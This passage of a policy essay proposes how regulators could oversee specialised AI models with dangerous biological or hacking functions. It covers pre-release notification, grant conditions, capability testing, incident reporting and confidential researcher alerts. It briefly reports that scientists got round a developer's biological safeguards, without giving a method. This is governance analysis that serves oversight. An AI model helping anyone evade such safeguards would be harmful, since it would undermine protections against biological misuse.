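The table assumes that the university group reads the list and comes forward. To make that likely, a law would need to require developers to notify a regulator before releasing a model with a listed function. A short form could cover what the model does, the data the group used and any test results. Toner and Fist discuss a registry in which large models must be registered before anyone can legally use, buy or sell them. The same requirement would give the university group a reason to register, since hospitals and companies could not legally use its model otherwise.

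Funding agencies could help enforce this. The American policy on synthetic DNA already works through conditions on federal grants, and a similar condition could require grant-holders to notify the government about listed models. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) criticises an earlier federal framework from 2024 for requiring review of laboratory experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous while largely exempting computer work on the same changes. A grant condition would correct this for federally funded groups but would not reach a private company or a laboratory abroad.

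The regulator would then need a suitable test. ABLE offers part of one, because it measures how well language models operate protein design tools. In its first results, leading language models matched or exceeded human experts at reasoning about such tasks and interpreting the output. A regulator could use this kind of test to check whether a new design tool becomes more dangerous when someone pairs it with an ordinary chatbot. The regulator would also need the power to delay release for a few weeks for testing, since otherwise the group could publish the model the day it sent in the form.

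Some developers will not notify anyone, so an override would also need reports from other people. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to report AI incidents, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. A reporting system for small models would have to accept reports about a model of any size, even if its developer is unknown.

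Incident reports would help more with hacking than with biology. Companies suffer many cyberattacks, and investigators could learn from early ones that a particular model was involved. With a pathogen, the first incident might be an epidemic. Near misses could give earlier warning, but only if someone detects them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got round its biological safeguards, though it did not claim that they meant harm. It could detect this because people use its models through its own systems. A university that publishes a model for download can't monitor its use in the same way.

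For biology, alerts from researchers are therefore more important. The AI Act's scientific panel is a useful precedent, but it can issue alerts only about general-purpose models, and only when a majority of its members agree. Under a broader override, any qualified researcher could report a specialised model, and the regulator would have to reply by a deadline. The reports should be confidential at first, because criminals would learn from a public warning which model to download.

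The law should also avoid punishing developers who look for danger, which Ball and Ramakrishnan see as a risk of any trigger based on dangerous properties. Besides requiring a specified test, the law could give developers more time to comply if they report a problem before release, and penalize those who conceal one.

If an alert comes after release, the regulator can still ask websites to stop distributing the model, and it can help potential victims protect themselves. Software companies could use a newly discovered hacking model to find and repair flaws in their own software, and DNA suppliers could use a biology model's designs to improve their screening.
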